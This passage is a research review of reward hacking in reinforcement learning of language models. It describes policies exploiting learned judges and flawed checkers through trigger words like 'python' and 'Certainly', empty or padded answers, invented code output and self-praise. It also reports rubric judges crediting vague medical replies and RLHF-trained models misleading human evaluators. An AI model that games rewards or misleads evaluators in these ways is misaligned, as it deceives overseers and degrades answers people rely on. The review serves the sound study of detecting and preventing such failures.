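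The two families of process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues studied failed in different ways. Skywork's models encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, while Qwen's encouraged very short texts that avoided mistakes by saying little of substance. Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues had searched directly for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen model looked robust in that test, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it.

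Accuracy did fall on easier problems, where it had room to fall. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the outcome reward. Training collapsed for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.1% to 31.2%. They avoided the collapse by using the process reward model only when every solution in a group was wrong. If the answer key is the only reward, GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, because all the rewards are equal. The process reward model can rank the wrong solutions in that group, but it can't make a wrong solution score higher than a right one.

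*Stop Summation* (2025) records even simpler exploits. Some policies learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing at all. These replies may have scored well because they contained no reasoning, and so no faulty steps. Other policies put their whole solution into one enormous step. The paper traces this to the training algorithm, which subtracted a baseline in a way that penalised solutions with more steps, so not every failure with a learned reward is caused by the judge. Adding verifiable rewards didn't always prevent failure. One run with a 7-billion-parameter policy combined them with process rewards at double weight, and training collapsed at step 365.

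### Tasks without an answer key

Developers who have an answer key can train on it, so learned judges matter most for tasks without one. The results above apply only partly to those tasks, and the peak accuracies apply least, because developers can't locate the peak without a key. The accuracy that a run settles at is therefore a better guide, and by that measure debate is more accurate than the judge alone by more than the two points between their peaks.

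It is less clear whether judges would fail sooner on open-ended tasks. A mathematical problem has a correct answer, which a judge can in principle find by redoing the calculation. An essay or a research plan has no comparable answer to check against, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones there. But their task was also unusually hard in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem. On tasks where the quality of the reasoning itself matters, a critic could win by pointing to the flaw.

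Final-answer accuracy also doesn't measure most of what people want from open-ended work, such as clarity, honesty and completeness. The experiments therefore can't show whether these qualities decline before accuracy does, or while accuracy holds steady.

The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The judge and policy also came from the same model family in both the Gemini experiments and most of Wang's pairings. A person judging a much more capable system's work may have quite different blind spots from these judges.

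## Which judge errors a trained model learns to exploit

In the mathematics experiments, policies exploited some judges but not others with similar flaws. The reason is hard to isolate in those runs because a learned judge makes many kinds of error at once. Several teams have therefore started with an exact checker and added errors of one known kind. They found that the damage depends much less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

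### Random errors

Suppose that a judge errs at random. It accepts each wrong solution with a fixed probability, the false positive rate, and rejects each correct one with another, the false negative rate. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, a correct solution earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

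A judge that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.6. A perfect judge has J = 1, a judge that guesses at random has J = 0, and a judge that accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones has a negative J.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference can teach the policy to prefer correct solutions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for training. GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average advantage of a correct solution exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are wrong, and write it as p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where training adjusts z. The average update to z is proportional to −p(1 − p) × J/σ, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together,

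rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. J is the only factor that can be zero or negative, so its sign decides the direction of learning. If J is positive, the share of wrong solutions falls towards zero, however small J is. Random errors then slow training but don't change where it ends.

To test this, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write Python programs and flipped test verdicts at random. The policy solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.2% with J = −0.1. The differences were in the predicted direction, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually have reached 20.8%. The theory also has an exception when training includes a KL penalty, because the policy then settles where the penalty balances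 the reward, and a smaller J moves that point back towards the starting policy.

Two checkers had the same J of 0.3, but the policy reached 16.0% with the one that rejected 70% of correct programs and only 14.6% with the one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. The formula for the learning signal, J/σ, may explain the difference. At the start, the checker with false negatives accepts about 4% of programs, so σ is 0.19. The checker with false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the learning signal is less than half as large. By the same calculation, false negatives would do more harm than false positives once the policy solves more than half of its problems. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes very large groups and equally hard problems.

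### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for randomly chosen mathematics questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, but the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH-500 test set still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped, where J is zero.

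Gupta and Joshi report that a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped. J is then 0.4, which predicts slower learning but no collapse, so the tolerance depends on the model as well as on J.

Another experiment helps explain why the Qwen model tolerated so much noise in its rewards. Lv and colleagues rewarded it for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. It still reached 70.2% on MATH-500, before its accuracy fell because it kept reconsidering finished solutions until it ran out of space. So most of the rise from 5% required no information about which answers were correct. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mainly brought out reasoning the model had already learned. The experiment with noisy rewards was therefore a lenient test, since the model needed correct verdicts only for the last few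 points.

How errors are distributed within a group of solutions also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short programming problems with unit tests. When they flipped the verdicts for a whole group of solutions at once, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free 89.0% at flip rates up to 20%, and was about 2 points lower at 30%. The true loss could be larger, because there were so few runs. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

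Flipping a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

which points in the right direction as long as e is below one half. Flipping individual solutions or test results at the same rate did more damage. At 10%, it lowered the best score by about 4 to 5 points, while flipping whole groups lowered it by less than 1.

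One likely reason is that the two kinds of error have different effects on hard problems. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group still gives them all the same reward, and the policy learns nothing. Flipping each verdict independently with a probability of 10% leaves at least one wrong solution accepted in 57% of such groups, and a lone accepted solution gets the largest possible advantage. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that flipping individual outputs would only slow training, so they flipped whole questions. The evidence against this assumption comes from only one or two runs for most settings.

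The policy couldn't learn to cause the errors in these experiments because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. A learned judge tends to make the same mistake on similar outputs. They also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. The two verifiers differed in both the rate and the kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

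A policy can also reproduce errors in an answer key. Earlier work had reported that training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only 5%. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) reports that a recheck with GPT-5 Pro and human experts found 16% of those answers to be correct. After the researchers removed them, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 9% lower than with a correct key, and lower than when training rewarded only the answer's format. A language model had generated the wrong answers, so a policy could easily arrive at them.

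J can hide such errors because it averages over all outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on real, incomplete test suites and found no overall growth in false positives, as a positive J predicts. But in one run, nearly half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that inspecting the tests could have identified beforehand.

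### Errors with a trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced checker errors that a policy could learn to cause or avoid. The policies learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was exact, except that it misjudged outputs with a chosen property, the *trigger*. The table shows the accuracy after training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy that started at 20.6%.

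| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% |

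False negatives tied to a trigger, a feature that made the checker reject correct answers, did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid the trigger. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. The Qwen policy started answering in Chinese, and a policy from another family, OLMo, added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

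When the judge gave false positives, the policy learned to produce the word that triggered them, and the effect depended on what else the policy wrote with it. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions. Soon nearly every output received full reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code to solve the sum and then invented the code's output. Training reinforced this behaviour, so the policy lost its ability to do arithmetic.

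To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They computed each output's advantage under the exact checker and averaged it over the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then trained 51 OLMo policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

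| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Frequent triggers that correlated with poor work tended to cause collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions instead of solving the sum. Triggers that correlated with good work spread along with it, even when rare at first, and learning then stalled. Rare triggers that correlated with poor work became rarer and did no harm, because the policy learned to solve the sums before the triggers could spread.

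When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policy never exploited it, and accuracy was close to normal after a slight delay. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen policy began to recover after about step 100. A likely explanation is that GRPO reinforces a pattern only while the judge accepts it more often than the average output in the group. A wrong answer that passes half the time stops benefiting once the policy earns a reward on more than half of its other attempts, but a trigger that always works can never fall below the average.

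The same error can affect two policies differently. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the trigger had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted nearly correct answers, this model's accuracy fell during training at most tolerances, whereas the base models only stopped improving. Its answers were already close enough to pass, so making them exact brought little extra reward.

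A checker that makes strictly fewer errors can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted near misses in only one direction. The one-sided checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

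Using the exact checker on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so they could still learn only from the exact checker's verdicts.

These were artificial errors in a single arithmetic task, although a 32-billion-parameter policy gave similar results. Real judges have many flaws at once, and developers don't have a list of what triggers them.

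### Seven flawed versions of an exact reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used flaws closer to those developers might build into a verifier. In its task, rules allow or block an action, such as a software agent's use of a tool. Ten features describe each request, and a 4-billion-parameter policy has to explain which of them led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision.

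The exact reward compares the features that the explanation cites with these sets. *Precision* is the share of cited features that matter, and *recall* is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation includes. The reward combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose that three features decide the case and the explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the reward is 0.55.

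The team made seven degraded versions of this check, each with one flaw, and trained the policy against each version while recording the exact reward. The policy started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Exact reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
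| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | Stopped learning |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | Signal diluted |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | No harm |

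Both hacked verifiers ignored irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every explanation earned full reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal. The 15% misreading rate applies to each feature, so with ten features it corrupts about 80% of explanations. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that policies tolerate 15% of flipped verdicts.

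Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier on explanations with known faults. They measured its *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. This was 0.504 for the verifier that checked only the decision, no better than guessing, and 0.208 for the one that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations above their true value on average. Finally, they did a short pilot run to see how often all the rewards in a group were equal. Together, these measurements indicated which of the four outcomes to expect: hacking, a halt in learning, dilution or no harm.

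In the original runs, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones when the same amount of ranking error reached the policy. An optimistic verifier can reward an easy bad habit, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good work. The audit was less successful at predicting the size of the damage. When the team repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Several planned tests did not explain the difference.

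The language model judge did no measurable harm. Its run ended at 0.865, close to the 0.871 average of the two runs with the exact reward. But the judge replaced only the program that identifies which features an explanation cites, and an exact program still compared those features with the true reasons. The judge never had to decide whether an explanation was correct, so this single run gives little reason to trust a judge with that decision.

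### Exposure

Studies that attack judges directly have found inputs that many of them wrongly accept, as Gupta and Joshi document, but such studies can't show whether a policy would ever produce those inputs in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured both the judge and the policy before training. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

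The expected number of rewards for a pattern that fools the judge is the share of responses containing it, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it and the number of responses in each training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time gets about 4.6 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time gets only about 2.3. Training should therefore reinforce the more common pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the rarer one at a higher rate.

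Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges that could see the reference answer. They tracked 14 families of worthless response, such as gibberish and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The policy wrote only 19 such responses by itself, out of 174,760, and three training runs without intervention led to no exploitation.

The team therefore taught the policy the patterns beforehand by inserting them into its fine-tuning data, a step called *seeding*. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated the shares between runs so that no pattern was always the most common. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's false positive rate alone identified that pattern in six of these runs, and the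 policy's starting frequency alone did so in two.

Exposure also best predicted whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all, but its advantage was smaller. In the 24 runs used for the main test, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97% of comparisons, and a higher false positive rate in 94%. Measuring the judge's weaknesses therefore gives most of the information about which patterns are at risk. Measuring the policy as well helps most in predicting which pattern it will exploit first.

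Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even at exposures well above the level that led to exploitation on hard ones. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of roughly

√((1 − q)/q)

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems. On easy problems, where the judge accepted many other solutions, a pattern could become more common only if the judge accepted it more often than the average response. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

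Exposure before training didn't predict how a run would end. In three of four runs designed to separate exposure from the false positive rate, another pattern replaced the first within 300 steps. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In four further runs, a fixed rule blocked one known pattern. In two of these, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first, and exploitation of another began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

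The seeding is the main limit on these results. In the main runs, seeded examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The team later seeded only two patterns, together 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all six runs. But all the runs used the same small policy and patterns that researchers already knew. Without seeding, even a judge that accepted every response with these patterns would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step. Exploited patterns had usually been rewarded several hundred times before exploitation began, and reaching that number at this rate would take around 10,000 steps or more. A stronger policy might find a pattern outside the list much sooner, and an audit of known patterns would miss it.

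### Why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts badly

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated

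(gold reward gained by optimising the proxy) / (gold reward gained by optimising the gold model)

and compared this ratio with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore of some use, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The test was also a fairly favourable one for accuracy, since all ten models had the same architecture and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers probably differ much more in the kinds of error they make.

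Later experiments show that the relationship also depends on the range of accuracies. Lv and colleagues trained policies to answer open-ended questions using reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net of only 4% of comparisons. The policy trained with the 65% model did much worse.

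Among more similar judges, higher accuracy can even coincide with more exploitation. Lyu and colleagues found that ranking their four main judges by accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, because the policy exploited some of the more accurate judges more often. The comparison is partly unfair because a single accuracy figure can't distinguish between patterns for the same judge. But in a retest of two of Huang and colleagues' verifiers, the policy exploited the more accurate one more often, as it had in the original experiment.

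A trigger, such as the rare score-raising phrase described earlier, can be too uncommon to affect the judge's measured accuracy and still end up in every output of the trained policy. But a policy can still learn from a judge whose random errors lower its accuracy by 20 points.

The judge's error rate also changes with the ability of the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without access to reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

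Wen and colleagues found that collecting test responses from the starting policy did not consistently improve the prediction, and that the quality of the responses mattered more than which model had written them. For best-of-n, the most informative comparisons were between middling and poor responses. For PPO, which changes the policy more, they were between very good and middling ones, because the trained policy's outputs move into that range.

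## Open-ended tasks: rubrics, human raters and released products

Essays, summaries and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers need another estimate of quality to measure the proxy gap. They can use stronger AI judges, human raters, or evidence from released products. Stronger judges may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Human raters work under time limits and miss errors they lack the knowledge to spot. Problems that appear after release are hard to dispute, but their cause is hard to identify because developers change many things at once between versions.

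### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at Scale AI to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a judge marked as met.

In each subject, the team trained one policy against a weak judge and another against a strong judge, and kept everything else the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model of the kind that developers often use for this purpose, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. To check the rewards, the team had a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same responses. The panel was not used in training. On responses from the untrained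 policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

With the weak judge, training reward rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, meaning that it accepted them at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

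exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points, and the whole panel rejects 16 points' worth of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
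| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates are far higher than the judge's error rate on a fixed set of responses. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. But the exploitation rate can rise even if the policy learns no new way to mislead the judge. Once the policy stops improving, genuine new credits become rare, while chance differences between responses keep producing false ones. Chance alone would not have kept the training reward rising, though, so real exploitation probably caused some of the increase in the rate.

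Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if all three panel judges reject it. This assumes that the three don't share mistakes. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but they matched human experts less well. Each scored about 80 against the experts' verdicts on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The strong training judge also scored about 80, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The comparison is indirect, because the experts graded responses from older models. The weak judge scored about 75, which supports the ranking of the two training judges.

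HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a partly independent check, though the grader is again a language model, GPT-4.1. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The other policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

### What the judges wrongly credited

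Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 false credits. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

Suppose a criterion requires a reply to warn against both ibuprofen and naproxen. A judge might still accept a reply that warns only about ibuprofen, or one that describes the risks of painkillers in general. It might also accept "check your other medicines with a pharmacist", on the grounds that a pharmacist would give the warning.

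The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. In the mathematics experiments with Gemini, by contrast, one trick spread to nearly every solution. Here the policy seems to have learned a style that made all these errors more likely. Its medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, and a longer response touches on more of the topics a rubric mentions.

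### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no other judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses per question. They then calculated the probability of each response under the same policy, with and without the rubric in the prompt. The *self-internalization gap* is the average of

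(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the two values are −1.4 and −1.0, the gap is −0.4. The gap is negative on average, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training against the weak judge should stop.

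The practical benefit was small in these experiments. Across three sizes of policy trained against the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the peak of training reward. The panel's score had levelled off without collapsing, so stopping late did little harm by that measure. The signal also depends on the rubric being good, because a policy that has fully absorbed a bad rubric would have a gap near zero.

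### When the rubric is the problem

The rubrics did have a problem, which appeared when Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained against the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

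The judges without the rubric also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The likely cause is what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or that ruled something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. The rubrics therefore resemble the incomplete objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, where optimising a proxy that correctly measures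 only some attributes sacrifices the rest. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since nobody has retrained the policy with reweighted rubrics to see if the problem disappears.

The 78.4% figure also needs some caution, because the prompt given to the judges without the rubric favours the original model's shorter answers. The prompt instructed them to pay special attention to factual errors, to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to score conciseness separately. No doctor compared the two sets of answers. Still, an increase in false medical claims is a real loss, whatever length of answer one prefers.

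The stronger judge reduced this problem too, but didn't solve it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

### Adding a known bias to a rubric judge

To study single errors in a rubric judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time:

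biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format) and 0 otherwise. For each bias, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, and tracked the ordinary judge's score separately.

Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The researchers dated its start to the step by which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478 and was related to the feature's odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If 20% of good responses and a third of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5,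 and the ratio is 0.5.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |

On each task, features that correlated with good responses spread sooner. This fits the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which triggers that correlated with good work spread along with it. But the six runs don't rule out the simpler explanation that the policy already used some features more often than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the other two runs showed no hacking because the rewarded features were too rare.

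After that, how quickly a feature spread seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. When the team asked the policy to use each feature, it succeeded only 66% of the time with the format, which spread the slowest in training, and at least 95% of the time with the others.

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without an added bias and 23.7 after training with a reward for self-praise. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, however, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 and the policy without the bias scored 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked the hacked policy.

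The team also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs by comparing early responses with late ones. It has access only to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, while general-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs had one added bias, so the comparison measures how well the agent dates a known kind of problem. Real runs, which can have several biases or none, would be a harder test.

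### People rating over-optimised summaries

The results so far in this section relied on AI judges to estimate the true objective. OpenAI had tested overoptimisation with human raters two years before Gao and colleagues' experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. To find out how far they could optimise against an early version of this reward model, they trained policies with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the people who wrote the posts.

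With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their preference fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. People judged the summaries directly, so a flaw in a gold model can't explain this decline. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so individual verdicts were noisy, but noise alone wouldn't make the measured preference fall as optimisation increased.

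The decline was avoidable. The project's best policy, trained against a later reward model with a KL penalty, beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The reward model was still biased towards longer text. When a labeller improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

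Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a mechanical score that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary's. When they used ROUGE for best-of-n selection, human preference for the summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. ROUGE's agreement with labellers also fell, from about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary supervised models to about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of those later comparisons. So a learned judge can withstand more optimisation than a mechanical score, at least when the mechanical score captures little of what people want. ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate, which makes it a much weaker standard than a good test suite.

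### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Stiennon and colleagues used people to show that a reward model had failed, but a policy that learns to exploit a model of human judgement may also learn to fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks where they knew the correct answers but their human evaluators didn't.

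In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments like these, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the problem's two easiest unit tests rather than on a learned judge. The tests were chosen this way because a pilot study had found that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests.

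The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They also hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. All earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 problems, each group evaluated outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

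| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

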